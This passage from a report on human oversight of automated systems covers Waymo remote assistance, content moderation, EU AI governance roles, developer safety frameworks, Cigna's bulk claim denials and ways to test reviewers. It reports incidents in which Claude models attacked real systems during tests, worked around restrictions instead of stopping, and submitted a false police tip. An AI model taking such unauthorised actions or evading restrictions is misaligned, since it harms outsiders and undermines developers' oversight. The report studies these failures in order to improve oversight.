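In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that a person can perform part of the driving task without touching the controls, such as when an agent tells a car what colour a traffic light is. Waymo had described an agent's answer as just one additional input. Koopman replies that the accelerator pedal in a modern car is also just one input to a computer, and nobody doubts that the person pressing it is driving.

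Koopman is right about requests where the car lacks the one fact it needs. Waymo's defence is stronger for suggested paths, because the car can check them against what its sensors detect and reject one that runs into a cyclist. It has much less basis for rejecting an answer to a question it could not settle itself. A company should therefore set qualifications and checks according to what happens if the answer is wrong, whatever the job title of the person who gives it.

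### The school bus in Austin

An incident about five weeks before Waymo wrote to Markey casts doubt on the companies' assurances. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a school bus stopped to pick up pupils on East Oltorf Street in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop.

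An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that had its stop arms out. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside the Waymo car. The Waymo car sent a prompt to remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another car passed before an agent in Novi answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and none crashed.

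Markey's office asked whether the agent held an American licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The agent was in Michigan, so neither the distance to the Philippines nor a Philippine licence requirement explains the agent's answer. A delay of the usual length does not explain it either, because the correct answer was still "yes" when the car moved off. The NTSB has not yet established the probable cause, what the agent could see, how long they looked or who employed them.

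Whatever the cause turns out to be, the design of the exchange left little protection against a mistake. The car had already stopped safely, and one agent's one-word answer was enough to set it moving again. A wrong "no" could have killed a child, while a wrong "yes" would have delayed an empty car by perhaps half a minute. Given that difference, Waymo could reduce the risk, wherever its agents are located, by requiring a second agent to agree before a stopped car passes a possible school bus, or by having the car wait until its own sensors detect the stop arms folding away.

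Waymo had already tried to fix its cars' behaviour near school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a defect in which cars that had stopped for a school bus set off again before the bus switched off its lights or withdrew its stop arm. All 3,067 recalled vehicles had the new software by the time Waymo filed the report in December 2025. The car on East Oltorf Street was running the same generation of the system a month later.

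More incidents followed, including another with an Austin school bus on 25 March, as Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports. On 9 November NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Austin's schools had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's six. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citation involving a school bus since March. This may mean a later change worked, but citations cover only violations that somebody recorded and pursued.

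The Austin case cannot show how often agents get this question wrong. Waymo logs every exchange, so it could find out by comparing the answers with video from the buses. The final NTSB report may include some of this comparison, but Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would appear in 2027 or early 2028.

### A responsible operator in British law

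Markey's office found no US federal standards for remote assistance. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The manufacturer must respond, but the notice does not regulate the remote assistants' work.

Great Britain has chosen to license overseers in advance under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act provides for "no user in charge" journeys, in which nobody in the vehicle is responsible for driving it. A licensed operator will have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during these journeys. In a separate role, the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives. One company may hold both roles. Regulators will be able to fine the holder of either role, and withholding safety information from regulators can be a crime.

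If a robotaxi in London made the same mistake as the one in Austin because a supplier's employee in Manila gave a wrong answer, the licensed operator would have to account for that answer, including how it had chosen and supervised the supplier. The authorised entity would have to explain why the software relied on a single answer. Passengers and police would not first need to find out who employed the agent. This is the Act's main advantage over the American position, where it took a senator's inquiry to reveal even part of that information.

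The Act leaves much of the detail to regulations, including what an operator must do to get a licence. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, with smaller passenger pilots from spring 2026. Rules on where assistants can work could become contentious. In 2023 the Law Commission of England and Wales recommended that the government prohibit remote driving from abroad until international agreements were in place. That recommendation concerned people who drive vehicles remotely, so whether a similar rule would cover an agent in Manila might depend on Koopman's question of when advice becomes driving.

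### People who review what classifiers flag

Social media companies use classifiers, software that sorts posts into categories, to find material that may break their rules. The software removes some posts and sends others to human reviewers, who also handle user complaints. Unlike robotaxi agents, reviewers often judge material that has already been published. Their decisions may become training data for the next classifier.

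In 2020 Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern School of Business estimated that about 15,000 people reviewed content for Facebook, most of them employed by outside companies. Software and users flagged about three million items a day, an average of 200 per reviewer. Facebook said in 2018 that training included at least 80 hours with a live instructor, followed by practice on a copy of the review system.

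Casey Newton's 2019 investigation for The Verge described work at a Phoenix site run by the contractor Cognizant. Reviewers handled up to 400 posts a day, often spending 30 seconds or less on each. They earned $28,800 a year, while the median Facebook employee earned about $240,000. They had nine minutes a day of "wellness time" to recover from disturbing material.

Facebook's accuracy target for reviewers was 95%, and the Phoenix site was at about 92%. Individual scores were a crude measure because quality staff checked only 50 or 60 of a reviewer's roughly 1,500 decisions a week. With a sample of 55, two errors give a score of 96% and three give less than 95%. A reviewer whose true accuracy was 97% would therefore miss the target by chance nearly one week in four. Newton found that reviewers argued with the quality staff over individual decisions, which is unsurprising when one decision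 could determine whether they met the target that week.

These scores also measured agreement with Facebook's rules as another contractor understood them. If the rules were unclear, or both contractors had misunderstood them, the score would not show it. Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged in 2018 that reviewers made the wrong decision in more than one case in ten. Barrett calculated that this error rate would mean about 300,000 mistakes a day.

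The work has injured people. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim by American reviewers who said the work had harmed their mental health. In Kenya, former reviewers for the contractor Sama sued both Sama and Facebook's parent company, Meta. Medical reports filed in that case in 2024 recorded diagnoses of post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of them. These reviewers had all joined a lawsuit, so the figure does not show the rate among reviewers in general.

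In January 2025 Meta said that one or two in every ten of its content removals might have been mistakes. It narrowed its automated searches to serious violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, and relied mainly on user reports for lesser ones. Meta's contractor in Barcelona cut about 2,000 jobs that spring after Meta ended the contract. TikTok planned that year to replace its own reviewers in Berlin, and many in London, with software and outside suppliers. In March 2026 Meta said it would use more capable AI systems and rely less on vendors, but keep people for the most consequential decisions.

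Software that reviews repetitive, graphic material could spare reviewers a great deal of harm. But if it handles the easy posts, the rest will take longer to judge, and a target of 400 posts a day will make even less sense. A company that cuts its reviewers in proportion to the drop in posts would be assuming that the remaining posts are no harder to judge.

### Outsourcing, distance and the design of the job

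A deployer can test whether outsourcing or distance caused a failure by asking whether it would still have happened if an employee in the next room had done the same job under the same rules. In Austin, an employee at Waymo's headquarters could also have misread the image, and the car would have acted on the wrong answer. On the present evidence, the lack of a second check was a failure of job design. So were the 30-second reviews and unreliable accuracy scores in Phoenix, which Facebook could also have imposed on its own staff.

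Exposure to disturbing material harms employees too. In 2016 two members of Microsoft's online safety team sued the company, saying that reviewing images of violence and child abuse had given them post-traumatic stress disorder. Reviewers brought in-house would therefore still need less exposure, more time away from the screen and good medical care.

Outsourcing more clearly explains the low pay and the confusion over responsibility. Reviewers in Phoenix did essential work for Facebook without Facebook's wages or benefits. In Kenya, Meta argued that the local courts could not hear the reviewers' claims against it, and the Court of Appeal did not reject that argument until September 2024. Because of outsourcing, the public also did not know who supervised Waymo's agents in the Philippines until Waymo answered Markey. A company can avoid many of these problems by naming its suppliers and accepting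 responsibility for their working conditions, although doing so reduces its savings.

Distance has caused less trouble than a lack of local knowledge, though people often confuse the two. Reuters found that in early 2015 Facebook had only two reviewers who spoke Burmese, while hate speech against the Rohingya minority was spreading on the site in Myanmar. By 2018 it had about 60 people reviewing Burmese posts. Many worked through an Accenture operation in Kuala Lumpur, far from Myanmar, but they could read the posts. Similarly, an agent in the Philippines who has practised on hundreds of cases involving Texas school buses may be safer than an agent in Michigan without that practice.

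## How AI developers divide oversight inside and outside the company

Waymo's agents and Facebook's reviewers oversee products that the public already uses. The companies that build the most capable AI models have to start oversight earlier, because their own staff test and use a model before any customer can notice a fault. The executives who judge whether a model is safe to release are also under commercial pressure to release it. The European Union has therefore asked these developers to separate the people who manage a model's risks from the people who check that work.

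### Four responsibilities

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. It treats the most advanced models as carrying systemic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. A voluntary code of practice gives their developers one way to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part, with a statement from the experts who led the drafting. The experts assumed this part would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

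Measure 8.1 of the code asks each developer to allocate four responsibilities. They closely match the "three lines" model that most listed companies use to organise risk management. In that model, the first line runs the business and manages its risks, the second supports and challenges the first, and the third is internal audit, which reports to the board of directors.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who may hold it | Place in the three lines model |
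|---|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks | A board committee or another suitable independent body | The board |
| Risk ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and the managers under them | First line |
| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking the owners, including by assessing risks | At least one executive who does not also run research or products | Second line |
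| Assurance | Telling the board whether the company manages its risks adequately | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate | Third line, plus outside auditors |

The third column gives the arrangement the code presumes sufficient. Small companies may use a simpler one, such as giving risk oversight to a single board member.

Suppose tests suggest a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. The head of research, who owns the risk, has to fix the model or hold it back. A chief risk officer judges whether the fix is good enough. An internal auditor checks whether the risk officer's tests could have detected a bad fix, and the board committee hears from both the risk officer and the auditor. "Risk oversight" in the code is therefore narrower than human oversight as this report has used the term so far, since a board committee can supervise the process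 without looking at a model's output.

Measure 8.2 requires that these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power for the job. Measure 8.3 calls for a healthy risk culture, and one suggested sign of this is that staff say in an anonymous survey that they are comfortable raising concerns. Both measures resemble the support that Article 26 requires deployers to give their overseers.

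Some of the wording is so vague that a company could argue at length about which independent body is "suitable" or what counts as the "equivalent" of internal audit. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, concentrates on Measure 8.1 because that measure needs more clarification than the other two. The report interprets the text, relates it to good practice in other safety-critical industries and gives developers a detailed checklist.

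### The case for internal audit

An internal auditor tells the board how far to trust what the chief risk officer reports to it about a model's dangers. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that AI developers need both roles. Most directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. The people who build a model often evaluate it too, and may play down a worrying result because they want to release the model. An auditor could ask why the company left out a particular test, or attend meetings to see whether staff follow the company's safety rules or treat them as a formality. Employees who fear retaliation could also take their concerns to the auditor.

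Schuett accepts that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers may come to control it, and that it helps only if the auditors can recognise a bad practice. The studies Schuett cites link internal audit to stronger controls and less fraud, but they cover industries other than AI. Well-run companies may also be more likely to have good auditors, so the auditors may not have caused these results.

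An auditor can also check the wrong level of the organisation. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's governance. Governance audits are the cheapest and stay valid longest, but they can miss practical failures. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it had not patched known weaknesses that attackers then used.

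Audits can also lag behind model releases. Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year. If a developer releases a major model every 110 days, which Gomez and colleagues give as the industry's pace, it will release about three between audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, roughly half the time between releases. A yearly audit is therefore better suited to checking who has the power to decide, which changes slowly, than whether the monitoring works on the newest model.

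A developer can employ its auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. An outside firm looks more independent, but needs access to secrets that could be dangerous if they leaked. Employees can work within the company's own security, but outsiders may feel that the company is checking its own work. Gomez and colleagues favour employing a head of audit who brings in specialists for particular reviews. They argue for this without comparing companies that tried each arrangement, but it fits the earlier advice that a deployer should keep someone in-house who can judge a supplier's work. A company can also change its arrangement later, as the British bank Monzo did when it moved from fully outsourced internal audit to a largely in-house team between 2018 and 2024.

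### Who holds each responsibility at three developers

The code requires developers to describe in their safety frameworks, which explain how they manage severe risks, how they allocate the four responsibilities. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, receives the complete framework. The public may get only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A role missing from a public document may therefore still exist and be known to the AI Office.

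The table maps three developers' published arrangements onto the four responsibilities. The entry for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, comes from its July 2026 policy, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December. The entries for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, come from the frameworks they published in April and February 2025 respectively, so later versions may differ.

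| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk oversight** | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board's Safety and Security Committee | Internal councils; no board committee named |
| **Risk ownership** | Chief executive and chief science officer | Chief executive or a delegate | No executive named |
| **Support and monitoring** | Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group | Internal councils |
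| **Assurance** | Outside reviewers; internal auditor not named | Outside evaluators; internal auditor not named | Outside evaluators; internal auditor not named |

These documents match the code's four headings only approximately, because the companies did not write them around those headings. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that it does not try to cover every legal duty and that separate documents deal with the rest. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI published its own account of how its practices fit the code.

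Support and monitoring is the responsibility most likely to overlap with another. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer in the first version of its policy. In October 2024 it gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. The code presumes compliance only if the executive in charge of monitoring does not also run research. If one person still holds both posts, Anthropic would have to assign monitoring to another executive or justify a different arrangement.

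Assurance is the least visible of the four. Schuett, whose revised article covers events up to 2024, found no sign that these developers had an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee, though they may have had them without disclosing it. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that anyone provided assurance about company-wide controls or about whether developers followed their own frameworks, although outside experts tested particular models and security firms certified particular systems.

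### Who can block a release

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations but cannot block a release, because the chief executive or a delegate decides. The board can reverse that decision, and OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the board's safety committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model with certain dangerous capabilities could go on general release only after a governance body had accepted its safety case. The framework gave several councils as examples but did not specify which one would decide or list their members, so an outsider could not tell from it whether the people deciding were independent of the team that built the model.

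The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads Anthropic's policy as giving the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust each a chance to veto big advances in capability. Zvi adds that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so outsiders mostly have to trust the company.

The trust can elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Since April 2026 it has also been able to request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, which assess how dangerous its models are. According to Anthropic, the trust approves the choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings. These additional powers give the trust better information but do not in themselves let it stop a release.

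A veto also needs a rule for when it must be used. Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if a model was about to reach a new level of capability and adequate protections were not ready. The version that took effect in February 2026 separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. The argument is serious, but the new policy leaves more to the judgement of whoever is in charge when a model reaches a threshold.

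On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause shows that a developer can hold back its products without a regulator's order, but not whether anyone else at Anthropic could block a release that the chief executive wanted. A dispute over such a release, or over when to end the pause, would be a harder test of the oversight arrangement.

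### Who watches models inside the company

A developer's employees may use a powerful model for months before its release to write code or help train the next model. Customers cannot complain about its behaviour during this time, and Gomez and colleagues found that most outside assurance did not cover internal use.

Anthropic's policy describes a plan it calls "eyes on everything". The company would collect logs of all its critical AI development in one place and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by people or models. This oversight is centralised, so a gap in the central team's search would affect every project.

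Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a review before staff may use a new model and monitoring afterwards. Software does much of this monitoring, after the model has acted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that, for some dangerous actions during tests, the company has added software that stops the model and alerts a person. That person has the same needs as any other overseer, including a deputy, a deadline and the power to keep the test stopped.

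The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. An AI model may find a weak argument that its developers missed, but it cannot provide independent assurance about itself. Claude does not meet the code's definition of an independent outsider, which is a person or organisation free from the developer's control.

Senior staff are harder to oversee than models. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate much of AI research, developers should have controls that even the chief executive cannot bypass. It recommends this for the whole industry and does not promise to do it if other developers do not. A monitoring team should be able to go directly to the board, because a team that reports only to the chief executive would be badly placed to enforce such controls.

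### A test that reached real companies

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access. One model attacked a real company's website in four runs.

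Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts, which are records of what the models did. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that the search found four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. This suggests a gap in oversight between the two organisations. If each thought the other had checked the connection, the diffusion of responsibility described earlier had occurred between two contracting organisations, where neither side's managers could see the whole task. Anthropic could have assigned a named person to confirm the connection before each test, whatever the partner reported.

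Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions, and in some cases it tried to stop the task. The evidence was therefore in the transcripts, but reading all 481 million at one minute each would take about eight million hours, or a year's work for more than 4,000 people. People can examine only the transcripts that software selects, so a developer needs to decide who chooses what the software looks for.

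### The false police tip

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

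In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the submission "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

Anthropic was searching for problems during those two months, but perhaps for a different kind. In August it checked recent tests of unreleased models for cases where a model had escaped its test environment or someone had set the environment up wrongly. Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025. It may also have been given internet access deliberately, as the later suspension of live access suggests, in which case it had not escaped. A search designed after the July incidents could easily have missed the tip.

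The delay suggests either that nobody had the job of promptly checking what models sent to outside websites, or that whoever had it lacked the means to find the tip. If nobody had the job, Anthropic should appoint an owner and a deputy. If somebody did, that person needs a better search, such as one that flags any message to a public authority for a human to review within one working day. Reviewing a small random sample of other transcripts would help catch faults that nobody had thought to search for.

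Reporting deadlines would not have solved the problem. Under the code, developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health, but the time starts when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that is slow to investigate can still meet the deadline. Developers should also make it easy for outsiders to report serious incidents, which may help when a model's mistake reaches someone outside the company. In this case, though, the recipient had little reason to suspect that an AI developer was involved.

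### Outside evaluators

Developers already outsource part of their assurance by commissioning outside organisations, such as the independent research group METR, to test models for dangerous capabilities or to review the developers' own assessments.

Evaluators do not always see the evidence behind a developer's claims. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive material behind them. This approach protects secrets and can expose a weak argument, but the evaluator may miss a mistaken answer. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the code asks developers to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models for monitoring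 after release.

An evaluator with free access to a model still has to pay its staff. If the developer provides the money, the evaluator has a conflict of interest, and under the code, anyone who depends financially on the developer is not independent. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Charitable or public funding avoids the conflict but may not cover every release.

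Under the code, developers must publish the criteria they use to select these evaluators and may not retaliate against those who test in good faith and disclose responsibly. Evaluators can normally publish within 30 business days, unless the developer justifies a longer delay because publication would increase a systemic risk. Anthropic publishes its own Risk Reports with some passages removed, so an outside reviewer may have seen evidence that readers cannot check.

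Evaluators can report that a model is dangerous, but they cannot stop its release and usually do not decide how much risk is acceptable. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, points out that developers also choose what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose these as decisions. An evaluator may therefore do excellent work on a question that the developer has defined too narrowly.

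The AI Office has more power than a private evaluator. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, but it still depends on developers for much of its information. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers' results are hard to compare because they use different methods and reporting formats, and that outsiders can see little of how companies escalate worrying results internally.

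One possible solution is to place evaluators inside AI companies. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed this for EU safety teams, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* seeks expert advice on embedded evaluations. An evaluator working there could learn whom to ask and notice when a warning goes unanswered. But after a year with the same colleagues, the evaluator might find it harder to criticise them. Rotating evaluators regularly and having them report to a manager outside the company would reduce this risk.

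### Whether outside assessment should be compulsory

The code requires outside evaluation of some models, and companies have reasons to object. The law firm Latham & Watkins warns in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the code's compliance and audit rules may conflict with companies' existing processes and divisions of responsibility. Outside evaluation also means sharing sensitive information and waiting for scarce specialists, whose findings may soon be out of date. A developer might reasonably argue that its own staff know the model better and could spend that time making it safer.

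Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, welcomed the requirement. It argues that outside assessment brings in a broader range of expertise and helps people trust that the results are objective. The July incidents slightly weaken the argument about expertise, because an outside partner built the tests that went wrong. But Anthropic had not noticed the fault either, which shows why a developer should not be the only one to check its arrangements.

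The objection about existing processes is the easiest to answer, because Measure 8.1 lets companies divide the work in other ways and the code is voluntary. Secrecy is a better reason to restrict what evaluators may copy or take away than to keep them out. Compulsory outside assessment is worth the burden for models that could cause a catastrophe, provided that evaluators can inspect the evidence and finish before release. Without those two conditions, it could become a formal approval that makes a weak internal process look stronger than it is.

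The shortage of evaluators is a more lasting problem. Suppose ten developers each release a major model every 110 days, or about 33 models a year in total. If a team needs six weeks to assess one kind of risk in each model, four teams would be busy all year on that risk alone. The AI Office has held a workshop on what qualifications and independence to require of evaluators, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Strict requirements will make each assessment more credible but leave fewer qualified teams, so regulators may have to pay to train more evaluators.

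## Testing whether the arrangement works

Most organisations that use AI will never receive a visit from the AI Office or an independent evaluator, so they have to test their own oversight. Confirming that a reviewer exists is easy but proves little, because a reviewer who signs off every output without reading it leaves the same signatures as one who checks them all. Gaube and colleagues warn that the mere presence of overseers can create an illusion of control.

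### Claims reviewed in 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system that the US health insurer Cigna used to review certain claims. For each test or treatment, software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of those for which Cigna would pay. If it was not, a Cigna doctor signed the denial. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

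These reviewers had medical training and formal authority. But the doctors did not see patients' records, according to former employees, and Cigna sent them monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Alan Muney, who helped design the system, said that reviewing each denial by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors.

Appeals were a weak check too. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal, which would have left about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials unchallenged. One patient, a physician, appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

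Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and does not deny anyone care, because the review comes after the treatment. In a statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), Cigna added that most patients pay nothing extra after a denial and that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm". The case is therefore better evidence about people approving a computer's output in bulk than about AI in particular.

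Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that at the end of March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. According to Hilton, three plaintiffs lacked standing because Cigna had evidence that it never used PxDx on their claims. But the insurance plan required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and Drozd did not accept that an algorithm could make that decision as long as a director "pushes the button". The ruling let that part of the case continue but did not settle what Cigna's doctors had done.

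The two sides were still gathering evidence when they filed their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) on 24 August. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the lawyers were sharing witness interviews with a similar case in Connecticut. Under their proposed timetable, arguments over whether the case can be a class action would run from 29 October 2026 to 15 March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027.

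### Why override rates are ambiguous

AESIA recommends that a system log both the action it proposed and the action the person took. A deployer can use these logs to calculate the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change. A low rate can mean that the system is good or that the reviewer is not paying attention. The table shows three invented cases, each with 1,000 outputs and the same override rate.

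| | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs overridden | Correct outputs overridden | Override rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, attentive reviewer | 20 | 19 | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| Poor system, inattentive reviewer | 100 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 80 |
| Good system, confused reviewer | 20 | 2 | 18 | 2% | 18 |

A high override rate is also hard to interpret. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier point out that efforts to prevent automation bias may lead people to reject correct outputs. The Act mentions only over-reliance, so a provider might design its system to encourage too many overrides. This would harm the deployer and the people it makes decisions about.

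A change in the override rate is more useful than the rate itself. If overrides fall from 6% to 2% in the week that a manager introduces a speed target, someone should find out why. Review times can also expose a problem. A reviewer who accepts an output in two seconds cannot have read a file that takes ten seconds to open, although one who took five minutes may not have read it either. To find out how many errors its reviewers miss, the deployer needs cases where it already knows the right answer.

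### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake placed among real cases to see whether overseers catch it. AESIA's "forced error" mode works in a similar way. In one of its examples, a system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the correct one. The provider supplies this mode, and the deployer uses it to train and test staff before the system goes into use. AESIA would restrict it to test environments, because a deliberate error in a live system could cause a real mistake.

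People in a test environment usually know they are being tested, so the results show only how well they can check when they are trying. Test cases planted in live work are a better measure of everyday attention. A deployer should use them only if it can stop any missed case before it affects anyone. An employer could, for example, invent a job applicant whose rejection letter would go to the tester. A hospital should not add an invented patient to an emergency worklist, because reading the fake scan would delay a real patient.

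*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that Article 14 mentions understanding a system's output but not its input, which can matter just as much. Seeded test cases should therefore include faulty inputs, such as a file with another applicant's transcript attached. The tester should also count how many correct outputs the reviewers override, as with a supplier's quality score.

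Suppose a team that reviews loan decisions promises to miss no more than 5% of errors. The bank seeds 60 errors and passes the team if it misses six or fewer. A team that misses exactly 5% would miss three on average, so the pass mark leaves room for bad luck. If the team misses each seed with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=0}^{6} \binom{60}{k} p^k (1-p)^{60-k}$$

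| Share of errors the team really misses | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 5% | 97% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 15% | 18% |
| 20% | 3% |

A test with 60 planted errors separates a good team from a very poor one, but a team that misses twice as many errors as it promised will still pass more often than not. If the test has 200 planted errors and allows up to 15 misses, a team that misses 5% of errors passes 96% of the time and one that misses 10% passes 14% of the time. At six minutes per case, the larger test takes 20 hours of reviewers' time instead of six.

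Good teams sometimes fail too. If the bank runs the 60-seed test every month, a team that misses exactly 5% has about a 30% chance of failing at least once in a year. After one failure, the bank should re-check more of the team's work and repeat the test with new seeds. A team that misses 5% has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing two tests in a row, so a second failure calls for changes.

### When reviewers recognise the seeds

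Reviewers may spot a seed because it has an odd name, round figures or no customer history. Suppose a team misses 20% of real errors but recognises half of the seeds and catches all of those. It will miss only 10% of the seeds, and its chance of passing will rise from 3% to 61%. If it recognises three-quarters of the seeds, it will miss 5% and pass 97% of the time, as often as a team that keeps its promise.

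The best seeded errors are real past errors with the identifying details changed. Someone outside the team should place them, and as few people as possible should know which cases they are in. It is fair to tell reviewers that tests take place, but not when. Afterwards, the tester can ask reviewers to guess which cases were seeded. If they do much better than chance, the bank should discard the result.

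Too many seeds can also make a team look better than it is, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. If 1,000 cases contain 20 real errors, adding 60 seeds raises the share of wrong cases from 2% to 7.5%, which may make reviewers more alert than usual. Spreading the same 60 seeds over 6,000 cases would raise the share only to 3%.

### Stop drills

A stop drill measures how long people take to stop the system and start working without it. The tester shows an overseer a realistic sign of a fault and starts a clock. The tester then notes when the overseer recognises the danger, when someone orders the stop, when the last output leaves the system and when staff finish their first case without it.

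Suppose an insurer's system emails 20 claim decisions a minute. In a drill, the overseer takes four minutes to recognise the fault and 11 minutes to reach a manager, who takes two minutes to stop the system. In a real failure, 340 decisions would have gone out in those 17 minutes. If the overseer could stop the system without the manager, it would take six minutes and 120 decisions would go out. If 120 is still too many, the insurer could hold every decision for ten minutes before sending it, which would give the overseer time to cancel them all.

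AESIA expects a system to have a way to be deactivated immediately, and also refers to a plan for restoring the work the system supported. A drill should therefore continue until staff have handled several cases by hand and the right person has approved a restart. Some drills should be held at night or when the usual owner is away, because a deputy who has never stopped the system may not know the password. Where people's safety depends on the system from minute to minute, the first drills should use a copy of it.

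### Tracing a past incident

Drills begin when an overseer sees a warning, but in a real incident the warning may pass between people for days first. An organisation can find these delays by using logs and emails from a past incident to work out who knew about it and when.

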